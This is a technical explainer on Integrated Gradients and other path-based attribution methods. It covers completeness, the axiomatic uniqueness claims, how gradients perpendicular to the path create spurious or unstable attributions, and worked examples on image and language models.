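# Artefacts and unstable attributions in Integrated Gradients and other path-based attribution methods

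## What Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence, a number called an attribution, which represents that feature's contribution to the output. For an image classifier, the attributions form an image called a saliency map, in which the colour of each pixel shows its attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and it remains one of the most common tools of its kind.

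People use attributions to check what a model relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" pushed it towards predicting a yes-or-no answer, an undesirable correlation. They also applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A specialist might consult the saliency map before accepting a grade. These uses assume that a high attribution comes from the model and not from the procedure that computed it.

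### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

One test case in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" is GoogleNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The network turns the pixel intensities of a photograph into a score for each class. Let F be the score of the winning class, which is "fireboat" in one of the paper's examples. Integrated Gradients aims to divide that score among the pixels.

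An obvious candidate is the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when pixel i alone becomes slightly brighter. In a linear model this derivative is the feature's coefficient, and coefficient times value is a complete account of what the feature adds. Neural networks, however, flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

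The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, so a derivative-based score would also be zero, even though the output depends only on x. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" blames this effect for the gradient picking out irrelevant features in a photograph of a fireboat.

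Real classifiers behave similarly. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tracked a model's output as a black image changed step by step into a photograph, averaging the results over 100 ImageNet photographs. The output barely moved at first, then changed quickly, then levelled off. The photograph is at the end of this last stretch, which is called a saturated region because the output hardly changes there. A derivative taken at the photograph therefore carries little information about how the output reached its final value.

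IG therefore starts from a reference input, the baseline, and adds up derivatives along the path from the baseline to the input. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average derivative is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output.

### Paths and completeness

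With more than one feature there are many ways to travel from baseline to input, and the route matters. Write b for the baseline, x for the input, and γ(t) for a path that starts at b when t = 0 and arrives at x when t = 1. A path attribution method gives feature i the score

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

At each point on the path, the score for feature i changes at a rate equal to the slope of the output with respect to feature i, times the rate at which feature i is changing. A feature that stays constant along part of the path adds nothing to its score there, even if the output is very sensitive to it.

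IG is the special case in which γ is a straight line, γ(t) = b + t(x − b). Every feature then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − bᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

For a photograph and a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and both the number of steps and the choice of baseline introduce errors.

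Whatever the path, the scores add up to a fixed total. To see why, follow the output along the path and write g(t) = F(γ(t)). By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

Now integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(b). The right side is the sum of the scores Aᵢ. Hence

Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(b)

This property is called completeness. The 2017 paper stated it for any function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, but that class is slightly too broad. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that the fundamental theorem of calculus fails for some functions in this class, and that ReLU networks have no derivative at some points. They proved completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output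 never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for F = max(x₁, x₂) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). F has no derivative anywhere on that line, so IG is undefined.

Completeness is a single equation, so it constrains the scores only weakly. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 scores (counting one intensity per pixel), and one pixel's score can rise by any amount without violating completeness if another's falls by the same amount.

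### The same total, divided differently

The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ shows how much the attribution scores depend on the path. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores must sum to 1. The partial derivative is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂.

Both features equal t along the straight line, so each score is the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is 0.5.

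If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 first and x₂ moves afterwards, the scores are (0, 1). While x₁ moves, x₂ is still 0, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero. When x₂ moves, x₁ is already 1, so the whole change is attributed to x₂. Reversing the order gives (1, 0). Lerma and Lucas show the general case in the unit square. For any rising path from corner to corner, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always fill the square, so bending the path moves area from one feature to the other.

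All of these answers are arithmetically correct. Neither feature has any effect without the other, and the function alone does not determine how to divide their joint effect. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the endpoints determine the total, but dividing it among the features requires further assumptions.

One could also average over several paths instead of choosing one. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. For the product it gives (0.5, 0.5), like IG. The two methods differ on F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG assigns the whole change in F to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues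 report this example and call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify the straight-line path because they could find no experiment that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the test images. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature has a non-zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internals differ. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features if swapping them never changes the output and their values equal each other in both the input and the baseline.

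The proofs rely heavily on two further axioms. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature the model ignores.

The 2017 paper's two uniqueness claims are incorrect as stated. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom. The second is that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

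The first claim rested on a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, where costs never fall when somebody demands more and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition is guaranteed for a network, because its output can fall as well as rise. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, used this gap to build a counterexample from a path that doubles back on itself. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may have a negative score if moving features from baseline towards input never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

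The symmetry claim fails because symmetry restricts the path only when two features start equal and end equal, in which case they must stay equal along the whole path. For every other pair of endpoints, the path can curve. Lerma and Lucas gave an example of a path that is straight exactly when the axiom applies and curved otherwise, though they called it artificial and saw no reason to prefer it to the straight line.

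Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since made the case for uniqueness more rigorous. Their first result is that IG is the only method using a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the attributions. If every feature differs between baseline and input, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones, and the path must be rescaled in the same way. Symmetry then requires all features to stay equal along the path, so the path must be a straight line.

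The other three results drop the assumption of a single path:

- Proportionality covers models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. With a baseline of zero, each feature's score must then be proportional to its value. Together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, this leaves only IG.
- Symmetric monotonicity concerns the score per unit of movement. If one model is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as a second model is in another, the first feature's score per unit must be at least as large. With completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, this singles out IG for smooth models; for ReLU networks the proof also needs non-decreasing positivity or a version of monotonicity adapted to creases.
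- The last result starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ 100 parts in 101, in line with the exponents, where the Shapley value would give each feature half. Anyone who adopts IG's rule for all such products, and requires the scores to carry over from a function's Taylor approximations to the function itself, arrives at IG for every analytic function (roughly, every function that its own Taylor series reproduces).

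Anyone who accepts one of these lists of axioms is committed to IG, so IG is not an arbitrary choice among path methods. But the axioms themselves are open to dispute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models, and they think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

A method can satisfy every axiom in the uniqueness theorems and still be unstable, because none of those axioms compares an input with its neighbours or limits noise. The axioms relate the scores for one model to those for another, the score of one feature to that of another, or the scores to their total. Even the condition on Taylor approximations varies the function and keeps the input fixed. Sarpong and Commey list continuity and Lipschitz stability, which would keep the scores of nearby inputs close together, as separate axioms.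 Lundstrom and colleagues proved that IG can lack Lipschitz stability when the network contains ReLU or max units.

This undercuts the claim in the 2017 paper's conclusion that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method. The approach rules out artefacts that violate an axiom, such as a zero score for the only feature that matters, but other artefacts are consistent with all the axioms.

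### The gradient and the directional derivative

Where those other artefacts come from depends on a distinction between two measures of steepness. The gradient ∇F is a vector that collects all the partial derivatives at a point, one entry per feature. It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the rate of that rise. The directional derivative is the rate at which the output changes along the path actually taken. On the straight line, measured per unit of t, it is

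∇F · (x − b) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − bᵢ) = ‖∇F‖ ‖x − b‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the path. When that angle is close to 90 degrees the directional derivative is close to zero, no matter how long the gradient is. If the gradient is (3, −3) and the path runs in the direction (1, 1), the gradient has a length of about 4.2 and the output does not change at all.

The sum of the IG scores depends only on the directional derivative along the path, but the individual scores depend on the separate entries of the gradient, which can be large even when their weighted sum is nearly zero. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) plots the directional derivative and the gradient's magnitude for an image classifier along the path from a black image to a photograph. After roughly the first third of the path, the directional derivative was close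 to zero but the gradient's magnitude stayed large. The output can therefore be saturated along the path and still change sharply with a small step in some direction off it.

Two failures of IG follow from this. One is spurious attribution, in which a feature that hardly affects the output receives a large score because the path runs through a high-gradient region. Kapishnikov and colleagues observed such scores on pixels unrelated to the predicted class. If such a score disappears on another reasonable path between the same endpoints, it is a path artefact.

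The other is attribution instability, in which two nearby inputs with almost equal outputs have very different attributions. Myana and colleagues describe imperceptible changes to an image that drastically alter its IG saliency map but not the model's prediction. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, found a related discrepancy in a small classifier with two features. IG gave some points much larger scores than others in a region where the model's output was nearly constant. These scores were positive for one feature and negative for the other, and each point's scores still added up to the correct total.

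## How steep gradients produce spurious attributions

Scores like those in Salek and Enguehard's small classifier are easier to explain if we split the gradient into a part along the straight line and a part perpendicular to it. The split shows how much of each score depends on the change in output.

### Splitting the gradient

Let Δ = x − b be the displacement from baseline to input. At each point on the line, the gradient is the sum of a multiple of Δ and a remainder r(t) at right angles to Δ:

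∇F(b + tΔ) = (∇F · Δ / ‖Δ‖²) Δ + r(t), with r(t) · Δ = 0

To obtain the IG score of feature i, take entry i of both sides, multiply by Δᵢ and integrate from t = 0 to t = 1. In the first part only the directional derivative ∇F · Δ varies with t, and it integrates to F(x) − F(b), as in the proof of completeness. Hence

IGᵢ = (Δᵢ² / ‖Δ‖²) (F(x) − F(b)) + Δᵢ ∫₀¹ rᵢ(t) dt

The first term divides the change in output among the features in proportion to the square of the distance each one moved. It depends on the model only through the outputs at the two endpoints, so two models with the same outputs there have the same first term, even if their outputs differ in between. Any other information IG gives about the model must come from the second term.

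The first terms sum to F(x) − F(b), because the squares Δᵢ² sum to ‖Δ‖². The second terms sum to ∫ r · Δ dt, which is zero, so completeness holds however large the second terms are.

The second term can add error, but it is also needed to attribute the output to the right features. For F = x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient (1, 0) splits into (0.5, 0.5) along the path and (0.5, −0.5) across it. The first terms alone give both features a score of 0.5, even though x₂ has no effect on the output. Adding the second terms corrects the scores to (1, 0). For F = 2x₁ − x₂, the first terms are again (0.5, 0.5) and the second terms are (1.5, −1.5). They add up to the IG scores (2, −1), which are each feature's coefficient times its value.

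*IDGI* (2023) uses a related split to remove noise from IG. It divides each step of the path, rather than the gradient, into a component along the gradient and a leftover "noise direction", and keeps only the first. Myana and colleagues summarise the method as weighting each feature at each step in proportion to the square of its partial derivative. For F = 2x₁ − x₂, this rule gives (0.8, 0.2), so x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Discarding whatever sums to zero can therefore remove real information along with the noise.

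### A worked example

The second term can also be an artefact. Consider a model with two features, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and let s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 be the average of the features. Define

F(x₁, x₂) = g(s) + 5h(s)(x₁ − x₂)

Here g rises smoothly from 0 to 1, reaches 1 before s = 0.6 and then stays there. The function h is a smooth bump that is zero outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 and has an integral of 1, so its average height within the interval is 10.

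On the straight line both features equal t, so x₁ − x₂ is zero and the output is simply g(t). Someone who plotted the output along the line would see it rise to 1 and level off, with no sign of the bump. But the partial derivatives on the line do contain it:

∂F/∂x₁ = ½g′(t) + 5h(t)

∂F/∂x₂ = ½g′(t) − 5h(t)

The terms with g′ point along the line, and the terms with h form the remainder. Each feature moves a distance of 1, so the scores are the integrals of these derivatives:

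IG₁ = 0.5 + 5 = 5.5

IG₂ = 0.5 − 5 = −4.5

The scores, 5.5 for x₁ and −4.5 for x₂, sum to 1, as completeness requires. A user would conclude that x₁ strongly raises the output and x₂ lowers it almost as strongly. Replacing the 5 with any other number k would change the scores to 0.5 + k and 0.5 − k without changing the output at any point on the line.

A detour runs from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6), then to (0.6, 0.8), and then to (1, 1). On the first leg h is zero and the features share the rise in output equally, so each receives 0.5. On the second leg only x₂ changes, so it receives the net change in output, which is zero because h is zero at both ends. On the last leg the gradient is zero, so the scores stay at (0.5, 0.5).

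This detour is only about 6% longer than the straight line, and neither feature reverses direction along it. The mirror-image detour through (0.8, 0.6) gives the same scores, and so does the Shapley value. The 5 extra points for x₁ and the 5 fewer for x₂ are therefore a path artefact.

The detour still crosses the steep region. On its second leg, the output falls well below zero and then recovers, but only x₂ is changing, so the fall and recovery cancel within x₂'s score. Shifting the original line slightly to one side does not remove the artefact in this example, because the parallel path still crosses the bump and gives x₁ 5 points there.

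Steep gradients produce path artefacts only if the slope in one feature depends on the value of another. The model F = 2000x₁ − 1000x₂ is steep everywhere, yet every path gives the scores (2000, −1000) because the slope in each feature is constant. With two features, the gap between two paths' scores for x₁ is, by Green's theorem, the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between the paths. In the example with h, this derivative is concentrated in the narrow band where h rises and falls.

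### Large gradients in trained networks

In image classifiers, most of the gradient can be perpendicular to the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that the length of the full gradient was an order of magnitude larger than the directional derivative along the path, and illustrate this with one photograph. If the ratio is exactly ten, with both quantities measured per unit of distance, the gradient is about 84 degrees from the path and its perpendicular component accounts for 99% of its squared length.

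That ratio doesn't by itself establish that the scores are wrong, because most of the gradient is normally perpendicular to the path when the input is an image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/388. A path in a random direction would leave even more of the gradient perpendicular to it.

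Kapishnikov and colleagues also illustrated the steepness by finding two images very close to a point on the straight-line path, one with a very low score for the class and the other with a very high score. Neither image lies on the path, but the score can change that much over such a short distance only if the gradient nearby is large.

Large remainders would do little harm if they pointed in unrelated directions at different steps, because they would mostly cancel. The average of 200 independent random vectors is about one-fourteenth as long as a typical one. In the worked example they don't cancel, because the remainder always raises x₁'s score relative to x₂'s. A second bump of equal size and opposite sign, between 0.7 and 0.8, would have restored IG's scores to (0.5, 0.5).

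Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether such cancellation happens in practice by comparing the gradients at t = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at all other steps for a photograph of a house finch. They found that the gradients tended to correlate, and concluded that correlated gradients on irrelevant pixels are one source of the noise in IG saliency maps. This motivated their own method, Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves low-gradient features first.

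*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead models the gradient along the path as a smooth signal plus noise that averages zero and is uncorrelated between points. If this model were accurate, using more steps would average out the noise, and IG would not need a new path. The finch photograph is inconclusive evidence against the model, because gradients at different steps could also correlate through a shared signal, and the cosine between whole gradients cannot distinguish shared signal from correlated noise. A better test would compare the scores that accumulate where the output changes with those that accumulate where it does not.

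### The saturated part of the path

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Facebook AI made this comparison in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They split the integral at the first point on the path where the output had covered 90% of its total change. The integral up to that point is the unsaturated part, the rest is the saturated part, and the two add up to the ordinary IG scores. They call this Split IG and propose the unsaturated part as an attribution method in its own right.

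They applied it to 2,500 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, using the convolutional networks Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The baseline was all zeros, the sum had 200 steps, and the output was the logit of the labelled class, which is its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities.

By completeness, the unsaturated scores of each image sum to 90% of the change in output and the saturated scores to 10%. If the gradient were parallel to the path everywhere, both sets of scores would be proportional to the squared distances Δᵢ², and the saturated part would be one ninth as large as the unsaturated part. The table shows that the actual results, averaged over the 2,500 images, were very different from this. The norm of a set of scores is the square root of the sum of their squares, and a cosine of 1 means that two sets of scores are proportional.

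| Measurement by Miglani and colleagues | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on the path where the cut falls | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of saturated part divided by norm of unsaturated part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine, unsaturated and saturated parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine, unsaturated part and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine, saturated part and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
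| Ablation score, unsaturated part (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Ablation score, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Ablation score, saturated part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Sensitivity, unsaturated part (lower is better) | 0.534 | 0.771 | 0.597 |
| Sensitivity, full IG | 0.571 | 0.807 | 0.712 |
| Sensitivity, saturated part | 0.671 | 0.915 | 0.896 |

On average, the saturated part was 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the unsaturated part, at least 15 times the ratio of one ninth. The component across the path must account for the excess. Summing absolute values instead of squares gave similar ratios, from 1.82 to 2.54. Moving the cut to 99% of the change in output lowered the ratios only to 1.57, 1.05 and 0.76, although the saturated part then accounted for just 1% of the change.

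Miglani and colleagues explain this mainly by the length of the saturated stretch of the path, where the logit is nearly flat. In a photograph of a harvester, the gradient was largest while the logit was rising. Once the logit flattened, the gradient fell but stayed well above zero, and the flat stretch was longer than the rise. On average, the saturated stretch covered 72% of the path for Inception-v3 and 62% for ResNet-50. Length explains less for VGG-19, where the two stretches were almost equally long but the saturated part of the attribution was still 1.7 times as large as the unsaturated part.

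The average ratios probably exaggerate the typical imbalance, because a few images with a very small unsaturated part can raise an average considerably. Full IG is the sum of the two parts, so the angles between the three vectors determine the ratio of the parts' lengths. The average cosines give rough ratios of 1.6 for Inception-v3, 1.3 for ResNet-50 and 1.2 for VGG-19. The saturated part is still larger, but by less than the original average ratios indicate.

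The attributions from the two parts also differ, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for every network. Full IG resembled the saturated part more closely than the unsaturated one, so an IG saliency map for these networks mainly describes how the model behaves after its output has nearly stopped changing. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the path to avoid saturation at the input, but most of the score still comes from saturated parts of the path.

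Those scores may not be spurious, because the remainder can carry real information. Miglani and colleagues tested this by ablation. They set pixels to zero in steps of 10% of the image and measured how far the output fell, once starting with the highest-ranked pixels and once with the lowest-ranked. They then measured the area between the two output curves, which would be zero if removing top-ranked pixels lowered the output no more than removing bottom-ranked ones. The unsaturated part beat full IG by 11% to 17%, and the saturated part came last on all three networks.

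The saturated part's ranking still picked out pixels that mattered, since its area was more than half that of the unsaturated part on every network. The test may also favour the unsaturated part somewhat, because it replaces pixels with the same zeros the path starts from, and the unsaturated part describes the model closer to that baseline. The result supports the view that IG's saturated scores contain more noise, but it doesn't show that all of them are artefacts. The experiment also did not compare different paths between the same endpoints.

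To test sensitivity, Miglani and colleagues made ten randomly perturbed copies of each image, changing each normalised pixel value by up to 0.05. They divided the largest resulting change in the attributions by the norm of the original attributions. Attributions from the unsaturated part of the path were the most stable on all three networks, but they improved on full IG by only about 5% for ResNet-50, 6% for Inception-v3 and 16% for VGG-19. They still changed by between 53% and 77% of their own norm, so cutting off the saturated part removes only some of the instability.

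Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting both the output and the gradient along the path before trusting an IG saliency map. Where saturated gradients contribute heavily, they also recommend comparing the map with its unsaturated part. Both plots are needed because the output in the worked example above looks the same with and without the bump, while the bump is easily visible in a plot of the gradient's magnitude.

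### Logits and probabilities

The measurements above concern the logit. Many users explain the predicted probability instead, which the network obtains by applying a function called softmax to the logits of all classes. Write F_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability. The chain rule gives

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c(1 − p_c) ∂F_c/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠c} p_c p_k ∂F_k/∂xᵢ

The factor p_c(1 − p_c) is 0.25 when p_c is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p_c is 0.99. The terms for the other classes also shrink as p_c approaches 1, since each contains another class's probability. So if a classifier is almost certain of its answer throughout the saturated stretch, softmax suppresses most of the gradient there, including the component perpendicular to the path.

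If the probability levels off near 0.5, the effect reverses. The factor is then close to its maximum on the plateau and smaller during much of the rise, so the saturated gradients gain weight relative to the rest. Miglani and colleagues derived these effects from the formula without measuring them, and concluded that softmax helps in some cases but does not solve the problem in general.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph that falls into the less favourable range. Inception-v3 classified it as a flat-coated retriever with a probability of 0.52, and the probability spiked along the straight-line path. At 0.52 the softmax factor is almost exactly 0.25, so it does not dampen the gradients at the end of the path.

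### Newer networks and language models

The three networks in the 2020 experiment date from 2014 and 2015. Nobody seems to have repeated the split measurement on vision transformers, the main newer family of image models, and the recent evidence is less direct.

Averaging over 100 ImageNet photographs, Myana and colleagues found that gradient spikes were noisier on the flat stretch near the baseline and on the saturated stretch near the input than during the rise between them. The result for the saturated stretch agrees with Miglani and colleagues. The flat stretch is a second source of noise, which Split IG would keep because it cuts only the end of the path.

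Myana and colleagues also estimated the noise in finished saliency maps. One estimator passes a small filter over the map to cancel smooth variation, leaving erratic differences between neighbouring pixels. They compared six attribution methods on six networks, including the transformers ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3. IG had the noisiest maps on every network, under both this estimator and another based on principal components. As defined, both estimates depend on the scale of the scores, so a method with smaller scores can look cleaner without ranking pixels any better. They also apply to the whole map and don't identify which part of the path the noise came from. Still, the results give no sign that using transformers removes the problem.

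Kim and colleagues argue that noise enters along the whole path. They plotted what each step added to VGG16's saliency map for a photograph of a water tower, and noisy contributions accumulated from beginning to end. They attribute this to the straight line introducing fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, because networks react erratically to fine texture before there is a recognisable object. This seems to conflict with Miglani and colleagues' finding that the early part of the path is cleaner. But the plot covers only one photograph, and the early part can be noisy and still be less noisy than the rest. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used VGG16, ResNet18 and Inception-v3, so they provide little evidence about newer image models.

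Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, used straight-line paths to find which connections inside GPT-2, a 2019 language model, matter for a task. Each path ran between the internal activations produced by an original prompt and those produced by an altered one. For the connection they examined, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, which they call saturated. Miglani and colleagues instead use "saturation" to mean that the output is flat, though the gradient can still be large. A stretch where the whole gradient is close to zero adds almost nothing to any score, so it cannot create large spurious attributions. It can still waste integration steps, and Zhang and colleagues used only five in this experiment.

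*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a case closer to the image results. It applied IG to the tokens (words or word fragments) in a language model's prompt, each of which the model represents as a vector. The path scaled all these vectors up from zero, and the output was the logit of a chosen next word, such as "liberal" or "conservative". With a sum of 20 steps, IG gave the earliest tokens disproportionately large scores and obscured "Columbia", which the paper identifies as decisive for the prediction.

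Plots of the gradient at individual steps suggest why. About 1% of the way along the path, the gradients were large on the first few tokens and declined roughly exponentially over later positions. The paper links this to the attention sink, transformers' tendency to attend to the start of the text whatever it contains. In the middle of the path, the largest gradients often fell on function words such as "and". The steep region that distorts the scores lies near the baseline here, whereas in the three image networks the excess came from the end of the path. Split IG would therefore keep the steep region, because it keeps the early part of the path.

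This is only one worked example, and its cause is partly the choice of baseline, since a prompt made of zero vectors is unlike anything in the model's training data. The scoring rule also matters, because *Jacobian Scopes* ranks each token by the length of its attribution vector, so positive and negative entries within a token cannot cancel. In the paper's larger comparison, IG did outperform the methods that *Jacobian Scopes* proposes on a translation dataset with the model Gemma-3 4B, possibly because that model alternates between attention to nearby text and to the whole prompt.

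## Why nearby inputs can receive very different attributions

The lines from a baseline to two nearby inputs start at the same point and move steadily apart. If both lines end where the model is flat, the two outputs are almost equal. But the attribution scores can still differ, because they include gradients from along the whole line, and the two lines can cross a steep region at different angles.

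### The half-moons demonstration

Salek and Enguehard's two-feature classifier shows this effect in a model small enough to plot. They used the half-moons dataset, a standard test problem in which two classes form interlocking crescents, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The features are each point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. They trained a three-layer ReLU network to distinguish the upper crescent from the lower one until the network's output was very steep at the decision boundary, the curve where the prediction switches from one class to the other, and nearly flat everywhere else.

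Salek and Enguehard computed IG from the baseline (−0.5, −0.5), which the network should give a score near zero, and coloured the data points by their attributions. The points with unusually large attributions of opposite sign were those whose line from the baseline ran mostly through the high-gradient region around the boundary.

These scores cancel in the ordinary sum but show up in the sum of absolute values, which was larger than the change in output for these points. (Salek and Enguehard propose an extra axiom, no-cancellation completeness, that forbids this.)

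Two points in the same flat region must have nearly equal totals. Salek and Enguehard also assume that each coordinate has the same importance at every point in a crescent, so the separate scores should agree as well. It is debatable whether every departure from this assumption is an error. Either way, the size of the scores needs an explanation, which a simpler model provides.

### Scores for a straight boundary

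Suppose the model depends on its input only through a weighted sum of the features. Let w be the vector of weights and let

F(x) = g(w·x)

where g is a differentiable function of a single number. If g rises sharply from 0 to 1 at some value, the model has a straight decision boundary, and w is perpendicular to it.

The partial derivative with respect to feature i is wᵢ g′(w·x). Along the line from b to x, the weighted sum is w·b + t(w·Δ), where Δ = x − b as before. The IG score is therefore

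IGᵢ = wᵢΔᵢ ∫₀¹ g′(w·b + t(w·Δ)) dt

The integral is the same for every feature. As long as w·Δ is not zero, it equals (g(w·x) − g(w·b)) / (w·Δ), so

IGᵢ = (wᵢΔᵢ / w·Δ) (F(x) − F(b))

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves this formula for single-layer networks. The fraction is feature i's share of the change in the weighted sum, and IG assigns the feature the same share of the change in output.

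The shares add up to 1. They all lie between 0 and 1 if the terms wᵢΔᵢ have the same sign, but not if the signs are mixed. Terms with opposite signs partly cancel in w·Δ, so a single term can be many times larger than the total it is divided by.

This happens when the line is nearly parallel to the boundary. If φ is the angle between them, then w·Δ = ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ sin φ up to sign, so the shares grow in proportion to 1/sin φ as φ shrinks. The scores stay finite because the integral above can't exceed G, the steepest slope of g, so no score can be larger in absolute value than |wᵢΔᵢ| G. Very large scores are therefore possible only when the model has a steep slope.

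### A numerical case

Take w = (1, −1), a baseline of (0, 0), and an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

g(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−200(u − 0.05)))

The output is close to 0 when x₁ − x₂ is well below 0.05 and close to 1 when it is well above. The table gives the IG scores for inputs with x₁ = 1 and different values of x₂.

| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
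| (1, 0.5) | 1.000 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1.000 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.000 | 10.00 | −9.00 |
| (1, 0.93) | 0.982 | 14.03 | −13.05 |
| (1, 0.95) | 0.500 | 10.00 | −9.50 |
| (1, 1) | 0.000 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The inputs (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.8) are 0.1 apart, and their outputs differ by less than 0.0001. But their attributions are about (10, −9) and (5, −4). The attribution to x₁ halves even though x₁ is 1 in both inputs.

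The difference comes from how much of each line lies in the steep band, where the output rises from about 0.02 to 0.98 as x₁ − x₂ goes from 0.03 to 0.07. On the line to (1, 0.9), x₁ − x₂ equals 0.1t, so the line is inside the band from t = 0.3 to t = 0.7, or 40% of the path. On the line to (1, 0.8), x₁ − x₂ equals 0.2t, so the line is inside the band for only 20% of the path. The gradients in the band are the same on both lines, and x₁ moves the same distance on each, so x₁'s score is twice as large on the first line.

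The output changes by the same amount along both lines because the shallower one, which meets the boundary at about 3 degrees rather than 6, also climbs the slope at half the rate. Most of the gradient in the band is perpendicular to the path, so it contributes only to the terms that sum to zero.

If the path changes one feature at a time, in either order, both inputs receive scores of about (1, 0). The large scores are therefore path artefacts in the sense used earlier, and in this example removing them also removes the instability.

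When there are many features, their scores can cancel severely even if each is small relative to the change in output. Suppose an image has 150,528 features, as before, and the terms wᵢΔᵢ are all equally large with random signs. Each feature's score is then typically only about 1/388 of the change in output, but the absolute scores add up to about 388 times that change. This is only a rough indication of how much cancellation so many features make possible, because a trained classifier's weights are not random relative to the images it recognises.

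Chalasani and colleagues also studied stability, which they defined as the largest change in the IG scores within a small neighbourhood of the input. To make this usable in training, they replaced it with a simpler quantity, the IG scores of the model's loss along the short line from the input to a neighbouring input. They proved that, for single-layer networks with a suitable convex loss, penalising this quantity is equivalent to adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to maximise its loss.

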